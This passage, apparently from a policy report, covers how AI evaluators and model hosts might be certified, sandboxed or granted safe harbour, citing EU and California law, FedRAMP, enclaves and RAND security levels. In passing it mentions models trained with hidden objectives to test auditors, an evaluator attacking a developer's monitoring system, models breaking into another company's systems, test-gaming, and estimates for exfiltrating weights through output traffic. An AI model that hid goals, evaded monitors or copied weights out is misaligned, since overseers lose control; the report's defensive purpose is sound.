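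An AI version of the trial could use a model whose weights anyone can download, so a new evaluator would not need a developer's permission to take part. The certifier could train a flaw into a copy, then see whether the evaluator found it. The certifier would know the right answer in advance, as the organiser of the water test knows how much lead is in the sample. It would have to change the flaw for each round, or evaluators would learn what to look for. Researchers have already run exercises of this kind. In one, cited by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

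### What the law requires of AI evaluators

No frontier AI law yet sets up anything like the Canadian procedure. The closest texts are the European Union's Code of Practice and two acts California adopted in September 2026.

Developers who sign the EU Code commit, in Appendix 3.5, to having "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the relevant risk and experience of testing models, protects information properly, and agrees to keep commercial secrets. The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria, and can forgo independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer searched early and found no suitable evaluator.

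The Code therefore describes competence but does not provide for anyone to certify it. A developer can reject an evaluator as unqualified, and the evaluator has no certificate to show in response. An outside certifier would fill this gap well, since a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody suitable existed if there were a public list of certified evaluators.

California's AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors will pay an annual fee. The state will publish information about them and take reports of misconduct from the public, and it may investigate violations and remove offenders from the register. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the company under audit during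 the audit, or take on an audit if some other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.

An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The general rule on conflicts may still cover some of these cases, but it is more open to dispute.

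The summary mentions no exam, trial or inspection before registration. A developer would learn from a registration number that Marlow had paid its fee and filed its details, but not whether Marlow could find a software flaw.

SB 813 goes further on competence by letting the state designate "independent verification organizations" with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the methods for doing so, according to CalMatters' summary, *SB 813* (2026). The responsible agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on how it will select and regulate these organisations, and it must hold working groups on standards and criteria. Each designated organisation will report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The office of Senator McNerney, who backs the act, describes the framework as voluntary.

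Lawmakers removed two features that would have made the system stronger. In one version of SB 813, a state commission would have written the criteria for AI auditors to qualify as verification organisations, and the bill would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law. Together, the bills could have created two stages, registration and then a finding of expertise. Under a still earlier version, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the easiest certifier.

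| | Tests competence? | Requires independence? | Grants access? | Lists names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | Sets criteria, which the developer applies | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No |
| California AB 1405 | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Yes, by criteria still to come | Details still to come | No | Yes, through state designation |

Other audit legislation includes Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). A shared certificate becomes more useful as more jurisdictions require audits, because each must decide who counts as an auditor.

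### Certifying a field without settled methods

A certifier has to know what good work looks like, and people still disagree about that in AI evaluation. The UK government worries that certifying an assurance process could imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make firms slower to change their methods as knowledge improves. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger. Official standards often take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. An evaluator could also learn to pass the certifier's exam without getting better at finding dangerous behaviour.

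Goyal and colleagues give a more specific reason for doubt. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's size, its access to a model's internals, and the number of queries it could make. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting a developer that had swapped a model's real answer for another one. Because the auditors were simulated, the results don't show how much access a human team needs. But if the right resources depend this much on the task, a general certificate in "AI auditing" would not mean much.

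Narrow scopes are a good reply to this. A certifier could approve Marlow only for tests of whether a model can exploit known kinds of software flaw, just as a laboratory may be accredited to test water for lead but not for bacteria. The certifier could widen the scope as methods settled. Brundage and colleagues would also keep an audit's goals fixed and let its practices change.

Outside certification works much better for some subjects than others. A certifier can check a cyber test because the attack either works or doesn't. It would struggle to certify that an evaluator can tell whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, because there is no agreed test for that. Testing evaluators on models with planted flaws would help, but a hidden objective that researchers trained into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

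Security practices are more settled than evaluation methods. Encrypting laptops, closing old accounts and reporting breaches don't depend on any theory of AI. An outside body could therefore start by certifying how evaluators handle sensitive material, then add endorsements for evaluation methods one at a time. Developers would get help sooner with security, which they cite most often as a reason for caution about admitting evaluators. FedRAMP is a precedent, since many US agencies can reuse its security reviews.

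### Few candidates, and the advantage of size

If certification is demanding, almost nobody might qualify to do the work. Developers keep making agreements with the same few evaluators, such as METR and Apollo. UK assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find and keep people with the right skills. The certifier would need such people too, and hiring them from evaluators would reduce the supply of qualified evaluation staff that it was trying to increase.

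Provisional status would partly solve this problem. Under a scheme like Canada's, Marlow could start without a complete record and earn full status from the result of one supervised evaluation. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers as auditors, since many already have the technical skills and would welcome the income. An organisation that lacked some expertise could form a team with others. For example, Harrow could supply the biologists for an audit while another firm examined the developer's computer security.

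However, provisional evaluators would need real work, and most developers will choose METR over a provisional evaluator such as Marlow. The Canadian scheme avoids this problem because vendors want the certificate that a successful trial produces. An AI certifier might have to pay for trials itself or run them on open models, at least until developers benefited from taking part.

Certification is also harder for small firms. Accenture can assign a department to an application, but Marlow has only ten people, so it loses a fifth of its staff whenever two of them are doing paperwork. The UK government expects that the length and cost of process certification would keep smaller firms out. Some rules also favor established professions. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants and accounting firms from some of its reporting and independence requirements if they meet certain conditions. The exemption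 is reasonable because they already answer to California's accountancy board, but it makes entry easier for them than for a new company of security researchers.

A certifier can reduce these burdens by waiving fees, as Singapore did, and by asking only for what the scope requires. A small firm can meet Canada's minimum of two qualified evaluators. A permanent office with space for a government observer is harder to provide, but AI evaluators who work on a developer's servers may not need one. The certifier can't remove every burden, though. A ten-person firm can't easily keep its advisers apart from its evaluators, for example, and excusing it from that requirement would lower the standard.

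The certifier should judge small and large firms on the same evidence from trials. If Marlow finds four planted flaws out of five and a much larger firm finds two, the size of the larger firm's compliance department shouldn't matter much.

### A certificate does not open a door

Neither California act requires a developer to give a certified evaluator access. Goyal and colleagues describe a continuing "tug-of-war" in which auditors seek more access and companies resist to protect trade secrets and privacy. A certificate would probably not have given METR equal access at Anthropic and OpenAI, since both companies already knew its work well.

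The effect of certification probably depends on why a developer refuses access. Hurel and colleagues argue that the lack of shared security standards leads developers to restrict access, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. A certificate would be useful to a developer that holds back because it can't tell whether Marlow is secure, but a developer that doesn't want anyone to look at its training records could find another reason to refuse.

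Supporters of certification therefore want to attach rewards or duties to it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buy AI for sensitive uses, such as health and defence, only if an accredited auditor has examined it. Investors and insurers could also ask for such audits. techUK says some investors already require evidence of assurance before investing, and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. These pressures work best on developers that sell to governments and large businesses, and would have little effect on a developer that keeps its best model for internal use.

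An evaluator that can't get the access it wants may be able to negotiate for a substitute. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries or computing power could sometimes make up for less access to a model's internals. A certifier could write such substitutes into each scope. For a fairness audit, it might accept a larger query allowance in place of internal access. For an audit meant to catch a developer falsifying its answers, it would have to insist on internal access and withhold its name from the report if the developer refused.

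## The case for controlling the workspace, or protecting researchers, in place of vetting

A developer that isn't sure whom to trust can still control what an evaluator could take or damage. Some argue that checks on people can be lighter if the workspace is secure enough. A separate proposal would let researchers test models already on sale without the developer's approval, and would protect those who act in good faith from lawsuits and bans. Few supporters of either approach want to abolish vetting, but both approaches would make it less important.

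### Working in the developer's room

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) favors on-site evaluation because the developer keeps full control over access to the weights and training data. It describes twelve ways a remote evaluation could go wrong and rates how capable and determined the culprit would have to be. An evaluator can post a login key online by accident, with no determination, while a state needs a great deal to break into the evaluator's network. Only one scenario, a rogue contractor, involves an insider who sets out to do harm, the kind of person background checks are mainly meant to catch. The scenarios are examples, not a count of incidents, but they show how much can go wrong even when all of the evaluator's staff are honest.

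Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical cyber evaluator, runs its tests in the developer's building. The operator leaves her phone in a locker and uses a laptop that the developer manages. The laptop won't accept a memory stick and connects only to the systems she needs. The developer logs what she does and can close her account within minutes. If she wants a transcript for the report, she puts it in an outgoing folder, and a security engineer reads it before releasing it. The engineer would have stopped the unedited transcripts that made Marlow fail Stage 2.

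These controls work best on large files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. If the developer limits exports to 10 megabytes a day, copying the model would take more than 270 years.

The developer can also run the evaluator's code itself. Marlow would write the tests, and the developer's staff would run them and send back the scores. Charnock and colleagues mention this as a way to start testing checkpoints before evaluators inspect the training process directly. Marlow would see very little of the model, but it would have to trust the staff to run the right tests on the right version.

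Courts and bank supervisors already use controlled workspaces. In US patent cases, one company's experts may need to read a competitor's source code. Charnock and colleagues cite the federal court in northern California, where the experts read the code on the owner's secured computer at the offices of the owner's lawyers. The owner's side logs every inspection, and the experts can't take the files away. But the experts still face a check before they get access, because the court's model order for such cases requires the reviewing side to name them beforehand so the owner can object.

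When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank must provide secured offices, workstations in a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. The lockable room also lets inspectors keep their papers from the bank. Outside members of the inspection team sign individual confidentiality agreements. Read-only access prevents accidental damage but would be too narrow for some AI evaluations. METR had to attack Anthropic's monitoring system to find its flaws. Charnock and colleagues warn that tests on live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt real work.

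The US government even lets people without a clearance into rooms built for its most sensitive intelligence, if they hand over their electronic devices and a cleared employee escorts them throughout. This is a weaker precedent for replacing vetting with supervision than it looks, because staff normally put the secret material out of sight before such a visitor arrives, whereas an AI evaluator comes to see the sensitive material.

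### The Five Safes

Statistical offices are a better comparison because their researchers do see confidential data. Many of them use the Five Safes, a framework that began at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). It divides a decision about access into five questions, which apply fairly easily to AI evaluations.

| Element | Question about confidential data | Equivalent for an AI evaluation (illustration) |
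|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Does the safety question require this access? |
| Safe people | Will the researchers handle the data properly? | Do the evaluators have the skill and motive to follow the rules? |
| Safe settings | Does the workspace prevent misuse? | Can anyone copy files or reach the internet? |
| Safe data | Could the data identify someone? | Has the developer removed customers' data and irrelevant secrets? |
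| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Does the report reveal a dangerous method or a trade secret? |

A strong control on one element can make up for a weaker one elsewhere. For example, a researcher in a locked-down environment can use more detailed data than one who downloads a file at home. This is a more careful version of the workspace argument, because it gives "safe people" less weight but still some.

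Britain's accredited researcher scheme shows how light the check on people can be. The Office for National Statistics requires applicants to have a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience. They take a free course on data security and on checking results for personal information, then pass a test. They also sign a declaration to protect the data, and their names normally go on a public register. Full accreditation lasts five years. The published steps include no questions about relatives, debts or foreign contacts, which a clearance investigation would examine. The scheme can omit these questions partly because researchers work in a controlled environment on data without names, and partly because disclosing personal information from the data is a crime.

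A researcher who doesn't yet qualify can get provisional accreditation for three years. She needs a fully accredited supervisor at the same organisation, who must oversee all her projects and accept responsibility if she breaches her declaration. She takes the same course and test.

Provisional accreditation combines a controlled room with something like a trial period, but it isn't quite staged certification, because researchers advance on their credentials rather than their record. A provisional researcher is supervised more closely at first, but she can apply for full status at any time by showing that she now has the qualifications or experience and passing the test again. ONS lists no review of how she handled data in the meantime, and no narrower range of data for provisional researchers. An AI scheme could use the same kind of supervision and add a review of how participants handled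 their access.

The same-organisation rule would be harder to adopt. A university usually has an accredited colleague who can supervise a newcomer, but nobody at Marlow would be accredited when it first applied. An experienced person from another evaluator could supervise instead. A supervisor from the developer would be easier to find, but would be overseeing the people meant to examine the developer.

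The UK Statistics Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria*, which closed on 23 October 2026, proposes two rules that would also suit AI evaluators. Anyone who needs access to the data to review research before publication would need full accreditation, so supervised provisional status would not be enough. A researcher could also lose accreditation for negligently letting an unaccredited person reach identifiable data. Marlow's operator did something similar when he shared transcripts with the report editor. The proposals also include a right of appeal, which most evaluators would have only if their contracts provided one.

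### What people remember and overhear

A controlled room suits statistical data because nobody can memorise a million records, but a developer's most valuable secrets may be much shorter. An evaluator who learns that one training method worked and another failed could tell a competitor without having copied anything. She may also learn how the developer's engineers approach problems, which is unwritten knowledge that an export filter can't catch.

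Evaluators may also overhear employees discussing a product plan in the corridor, or see one on a whiteboard. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators physically apart from work they aren't assessing. But they also expect employees to be more open in informal conversation, and perhaps to raise concerns they haven't taken to management. Moving evaluators to another floor would therefore protect some trade secrets, but the evaluators would also miss some useful warnings.

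Notes pose a similar problem. The developer could have a lawyer check them, or leave them with a third party, before the evaluator takes them away. But if the developer reads every page, it learns which criticisms are coming before the evaluator has finished the work. It would be better for the third party to search the notes only for agreed categories of secret.

Vetting and cooling-off periods are therefore still useful alongside these controls. A developer could relax its checks on someone who only receives scores from tests that the developer's own staff ran. It has much less reason to relax them for an operator who works with the safeguards off, because she could remember a dangerous answer as easily as a trade secret.

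### Protecting the evaluator's questions

Session logs create a different problem because they record the evaluator's test questions. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals for secure access protect the developer's secrets and neglect the evaluator's. If questions get into a model's training data, even by accident, the model may score well because it has already seen them. Some tests, such as those on cyberattacks, may also contain information that would be dangerous if misused.

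Knowing how an evaluator scores a test can help a developer cheat even if it never sees the questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised official tests from signals such as speed and steering-wheel position, and the pollution controls worked less well at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is using its model.

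A developer can promise not to retain an evaluator's questions, as OpenAI offered to do for GPT-5's evaluators, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that the evaluator could verify this. Schemes in which the developer approves the evaluator's code before running it don't keep the evaluator's work confidential either, because the developer's staff can read the method.

There is a case for letting developers see how evaluators plan to test their models. After METR, then called ARC, tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more information about the model would achieve much of the same benefit. Their reply is convincing when an evaluator wants to reuse a fixed set of questions. In a one-off investigation of a developer's own systems, help from the developer's engineers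 is probably more useful than secrecy.

#### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can hide the developer's model weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. It is a protected environment on a computer whose chips encrypt the environment's memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware also signs a digital fingerprint of the software running inside. The developer and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches that of the software they agreed to use. If it does, each sends in its material.

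Each side must also approve the other's code before it runs. If some of the code is secret, its owner can redact those lines, and a program checks that they use only approved functions that can't send data out. The enclave returns the results to whichever side the parties chose, then shuts down.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August that Google DeepMind had tried this with a commercial model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions to test the same model. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the model's responses. An earlier trial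 in 2024 involved Anthropic and the UK's AISI but used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a dataset.

The 2026 pilot was a real advance, but the evaluators still had to trust Google in several ways. An enclave's security normally depends on the cloud company and the chipmaker not conspiring against the user. Here, Google owned both the cloud and the model, and its own service verified the fingerprint. Some of Google's code was also too difficult to rewrite in a form outsiders could inspect. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. Using a different cloud company and an independent verification service would make the protection stronger.

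Model size is another limit. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The pilot ran a commercial model on a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many chips with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or for OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, put the computing overhead below 5%. They say legal agreements and code review take more effort. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind, partly to inform voluntary standards.

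An enclave could replace much of the vetting meant to prevent theft of the weights, since even a spy on the evaluator's staff would never see them. It does little to keep dangerous answers from the evaluator, who may need to read them to grade them. It also prevents the developer from checking whether the questions are on the agreed subject. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a neutral intermediary could watch the whole evaluation and tell each side only what it needs to know, though someone would then have to vet the intermediary.

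### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

Controlled rooms and enclaves help only evaluators whom a developer has agreed to work with. In Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and four colleagues argue that developers should protect everyone else by offering a safe harbour for good-faith testing, a promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they test a model responsibly. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024.

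The paper found that companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research. For instance, researchers were not allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to look for threats to national security. Some companies had suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. Researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software are better off, because many companies promise not to sue them and US Justice Department policy gives them some protection.

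The best argument for a safe harbour is that criminals ignore terms of service, so banning jailbreaking of a model already on sale mostly deters honest people, who would have reported what they found. A safe harbour would also let in many more kinds of expert than a developer could vet. The main difficulty is that someone caught misusing a model could claim to be doing research. Developers could reduce that risk by protecting only people who report flaws promptly, stay out of other users' data and don't publish working instructions for serious harm. They might also ask researchers to register tests beforehand, though that would bring back a mild form of vetting.

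Developers had adopted only parts of the idea by February 2025. Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven companies reviewed offered comprehensive protection, although some paid researchers who found security flaws. OpenAI had gone somewhat further in 2024 by extending its protection for security researchers to some academic work on model safety. By contrast, its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme checks researchers' identity first.

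A developer's promise also doesn't bind anyone else. If a researcher's test leads a model to break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, that company could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges.

A safe harbour works much better for public models than for model internals. A researcher with an ordinary account can already send queries and needs only an assurance that the developer won't punish her for them. She can't read activations, examine training records or use a helpful-only model unless the developer gives her access. Leaks from those systems could also do more harm, and deciding afterwards whether a researcher acted in good faith doesn't recover stolen weights.

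For internal work, Charnock and colleagues would put a safe harbour in the evaluation contract. The developer would promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and the evaluator would lose that protection by going outside it. This would help an evaluator such as Marlow, which can't afford a lawsuit over an unwelcome finding. But the developer may want to monitor the tests to check that Marlow stays within scope, and could then see the questions Marlow wants to keep secret.

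## Admitting the companies that host the models

A developer can control an evaluator by having it work in a locked room in the developer's offices. But many developers rent the computers their models run on, and the company that owns those computers controls the room they are in and already has staff working there. These developers can't rely on a secure workspace alone to protect a model from its host, so they have to decide how far to trust the host.

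### Why a host is harder to admit than an evaluator

An evaluator such as Marlow, the hypothetical cyber evaluator, works for a few weeks through accounts that the developer can close, while a compute provider holds the machines for years. If the relationship goes wrong, the developer can stop using the machines, but the provider's technicians can still open the cabinets.

Some of those technicians can do damage without a login. Someone who replaces a failed drive leaves with the old one, and a network engineer can copy traffic or open a new route out of the building. The host also has suppliers, such as server makers and contractors who adjust its cooling systems remotely, so a developer that admits one host may be relying on dozens of companies it has never dealt with.

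Leaving a host is slow too. Copying a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit link takes only about 13 minutes, but finding enough chips elsewhere to run it is hard. If a developer removes a host that does 10% of the work of serving a model, the remaining hosts have to do about 11% more. If the host does half the work, they have to do twice as much. The developer's threat to leave becomes less credible as the host's share grows, so the most demanding checks should come before the developer depends on the host.

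In their matrix of access types and risks, Hurel and colleagues rate compute infrastructure "high" for credential compromise and for access persistence. It is the only type of access they rate "high" for credential compromise, because infrastructure logins are valuable targets. They describe infrastructure access as the "hardest to detect and revoke". They rate it "medium" for model theft, manipulation, weaponisation and accidental exposure, and "low" for capability reconstruction and safety bypass.

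These ratings are for evaluators with some access to the infrastructure, and the theft rating looks too low for a host. The taskforce had in mind side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use, but a host's administrator may be able to simply copy the file.

### FedRAMP's four classes

FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, has a detailed tiered scheme for hosts and replaced most of its rules in 2026. It now issues "certifications" instead of "authorizations" because, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, too many people took a "FedRAMP authorization" to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk of using a service. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use a certified service, and an AI developer could do the same with a certified host.

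FedRAMP offers four classes of certification. Providers can earn them through a new process called 20x or an older one called Rev5. Rev5 will take no new applications after 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

| 20x class | Replaces | Entry evidence | State in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | A completed readiness report or a SOC 2 Type II report | Open since 3 August |
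| B | Low | Assessment by an assessor FedRAMP recognises | Open since 31 August |
| C | Moderate | As for B, against stricter requirements | Open since 31 August; first full certificate announced on 2 November |
| D | High | Proposed: six months at Class C without corrective action, plus new checks | Pilot still to come |

A SOC 2 Type II report comes from an accounting firm that has tested whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Many commercial hosts already have one, so entering through Class A takes them little extra work. FedRAMP (2026) explained in July that Class A is temporary, and that a provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class once its Class A service has a federal customer.

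Class D comes closest to promoting providers on their track record. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal from September, reserves it for work in which a failure could cause "catastrophic harm, including loss of life". Once a pilot had ended, a provider would have to hold a Class C certificate for six months without corrective action before applying. FedRAMP would also examine foreign ownership and require the service to run only on certified suppliers. FedRAMP announced changes to the plan on 16 November, and Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026) reports that the pilot has been delayed until January 2027.

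#### The assessors

Most providers hire private assessors to inspect them for FedRAMP, which admits those assessors in two stages. An assessor first joins a programme run by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), where it should expect to spend at least a year, and only then can it apply for FedRAMP's recognition.

To keep that recognition, an assessor has to complete at least two assessments every two years and pass an annual check by A2LA, with a full reassessment every second year. It must report any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. It can't assess a service within two years of advising on it. If FedRAMP revokes an assessor's recognition twice, the assessor can never get it back.

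An AI developer could copy several of these rules for its evaluators as well as its hosts. The 48-hour rule is particularly useful because a change of owner can suddenly make a trusted company risky. The minimum workload would be harder to copy, since a small AI evaluator can't do two assessments if no developer gives it access.

#### Monitoring and removal

Certified providers must file quarterly reports and announce significant changes to their systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Assessors also need evidence that security measures are in place. For example, if a company's documents describe firewall rules that block certain traffic, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires the company to check that those rules exist and supply the evidence. Emergency deadlines depend on the provider's class.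 By default, a Class D provider has 12 hours to tell FedRAMP when it expects to fix an urgent problem, while a Class B provider has until the third business day.

FedRAMP tests whether providers can be reached. In July 2026 it emailed the security contacts of the services it had certified. It counted 652 services that responded and ten that did not, even after it sent four follow-up emails and asked their government customers for help. FedRAMP named the ten publicly and said they would lose their certificates on 5 August unless they submitted a plan for correcting the fault by 4 August. One of the ten belonged to a large company, Accenture Federal Services, part of the group that Anthropic chose for embedded evaluation.

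The test shows only that somebody reads the inbox, but it is easy to run, and a host that ignores an urgent message for a week is a poor place to keep model weights. FedRAMP also sensibly warned the providers and set a deadline before removing any of them. According to FedRAMP's list of changes, its public marketplace now marks services that are "in remediation" and logs each service's certification history. An AI developer choosing a host could check there for past problems.

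When a provider's certificate is revoked, a government agency that depends on its service still has to find another provider and transfer its work. In the meantime, the old provider still holds the drives with the agency's data.

#### The companies that own the buildings

FedRAMP built 20x for software companies that run their services on somebody else's certified cloud. It acknowledges that it "deprioritized" a route for providers that operate their own physical infrastructure. The main hosts of frontier models own their buildings and chips, so they can't yet use 20x for that infrastructure. FedRAMP plans to add a route in its rules for 2027, partly by accepting certificates that data-centre operators already hold.

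Such a company can still apply under Rev5 until June 2027, and an existing Rev5 certificate stays active until at least the end of 2028. Rev5 requires physical protection and personnel security, including locked doors and staff screening, so this older process is currently the more useful one for AI hosting, although FedRAMP is winding it down.

### The Defense Department's impact levels

The US Defense Department goes further than FedRAMP by sorting hosts according to the information they will hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) assigns each cloud service an impact level. The department merged levels 1 and 3 into other levels, so the numbering skips them.

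| Impact level | Information | Extra demands on the host |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Little beyond FedRAMP's old Moderate level |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | More security controls; only US citizens, nationals or permanent residents may have access to the data |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified material, including some national security systems | As for level 4, with hardware kept apart from non-government customers |
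| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Dedicated hardware in an approved site, run by US citizens with clearances |

A host applies with a FedRAMP package or an equivalent independent assessment, and evidence that it meets the department's own requirements. If DISA is satisfied, it grants a provisional authorisation. The military customer then decides whether to use the service for a particular system. After that, the host submits regular scan results, undergoes an annual assessment and seeks approval for major changes. DISA can withdraw the provisional authorisation if the host stops meeting the requirements.

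A host can apply directly for level 5 without years of good work at level 4. The levels still suggest a good rule for AI developers, which is to separate hardware as well as accounts when the material becomes more sensitive, so that unreleased weights don't share a server with an unrelated customer's website.

A case from 2025 shows how a personnel rule can fail in practice. ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered commands for the engineers, but many escorts lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

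The escorts had the right nationality and clearance, but these did not make them capable supervisors. A developer that lets a host use remote support should therefore ask whether the person watching the session could recognise an attack. If nobody at the host could, supervising the session adds little protection.

### Permission to receive the chips

The US Commerce Department created the Data Center Validated End User programme in October 2024 so that an approved data centre abroad could receive advanced AI chips without a separate export licence for every shipment.

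An applicant must describe its owners, its current and likely customers, its physical and computer security, its suppliers, and its ties to countries that the United States considers a threat. It must also let US officials inspect the site. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, reviews the application. An approved operator keeps records, files reports and accepts further inspections.

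The 2024 version has no trial period. The committee approves particular chips for particular places, and an operator that wants more must apply again. In January 2025 Commerce issued a much broader rule that would have split the status into two types. Operators with "national" status could have accumulated the equivalent of up to about 320,000 advanced chips in one country over two years. Their allowance would have grown in steps, according to a schedule rather than their conduct. In May 2025 Commerce said it would rescind this rule and not enforce it. An operator applying now should confirm with Commerce which version of the rule is in use.

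The government can withdraw validated end-user status from a company that breaks its conditions or gives false information. It can also withdraw the status for policy reasons. In August 2025 Commerce announced that it would end the older, general form of the status for chip factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. It described this as closing a loophole in export policy and did not accuse either company of breaking the rules. A developer whose host depends on the status could therefore lose planned capacity even if neither had done anything wrong.

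The programme is useful for model security mainly because it makes a host disclose its owners, customers and suppliers, which a developer would also want to know. But approval to receive chips is little evidence that a technician at the host couldn't copy the model weights that run on those chips.

### How much protection the weights need

Unlike these schemes, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, takes model weights as its starting point. It lists 38 ways to attack weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

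| Level | Attacker | What it might mean for a host (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Locked rooms, updated software, sensible passwords |
| SL2 | A capable professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Hardware keys for logins, encrypted drives, prompt closure of old accounts |
| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Few people near the weights, two-person work, regular attack tests |
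| SL4 | A state's ordinary operation: about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | Separate hardware, inspected parts, tight limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | A leading state's top-priority operation: about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated networks and specially designed hardware |

RAND's security levels are a much better test than a checklist, because two hosts with identical certificates may face very different thieves. SL3 is the first level that deals seriously with insiders, so it is a sensible minimum for any host whose staff could reach secret weights. In 2024, RAND thought that reaching SL5 would probably take help from the national security community, so a host that claims SL5 should expect close scrutiny.

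The levels are hard to certify directly because an auditor can't easily check whether a host would survive a billion-dollar attack. They work best as a target from which to derive specific tests, such as whether the host shreds its old drives.

RAND recommends limiting how much data can leave, which is harder for a host than for an evaluator. A cap of 10 megabytes a day would suit Marlow, but a host that serves customers has to send out their answers. Suppose a site produces 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or roughly 35 gigabytes a day. A thief who took over the whole outgoing stream could remove a one-terabyte model in 29 days, or in about eight years if they could hide in only 1% of it. A cap is still worth having, as long as somebody also watches what the traffic contains.

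### What developers publish about their hosts

Very little is public about what developers require of the companies that host their models. No major developer appears to have published the security terms of a hosting contract.

OpenAI has come closest to listing demands for hosts. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), it called for data centres with strict access controls, constant monitoring, two-person rules, destruction of old data, and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. It also called for chips that keep weights encrypted until they reach the processor. But these were hopes for the industry, and OpenAI did not say which of its hosts met them. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in a partner's environment. That at least puts hosts within the policy's scope, though outsiders can't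 read the documentation.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how much 16 companies disclosed by checking their public documents, up to the end of 2024, for evidence that each had kept its 2023 promises. For weight security, they looked for cybersecurity practices for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on who can reach the weights. The average score for weight security was 17%, or eight of a possible 48 points, and eleven companies scored zero.

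All eight points went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three of those five run large clouds as well as developing models, so some of the most important hosts disclosed something. Nvidia and Meta were among the companies that scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could still score zero. They accept that a company may have good reasons to keep details of its security private. They also criticise the promises for treating every company alike, because a commitment to weight security makes little sense for a firm that mostly doesn't develop models. A separate commitment for hosts would be a clear improvement, and could require each host to publish who checks its staff and how quickly it closes old accounts, information that would be of little use to a thief.

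The figures are almost two years old, and some developers have since published more about their own security. But outsiders still have no document they can check to find out whether a cloud company's staff could access a particular model's weights.

### A new operator earns its way in

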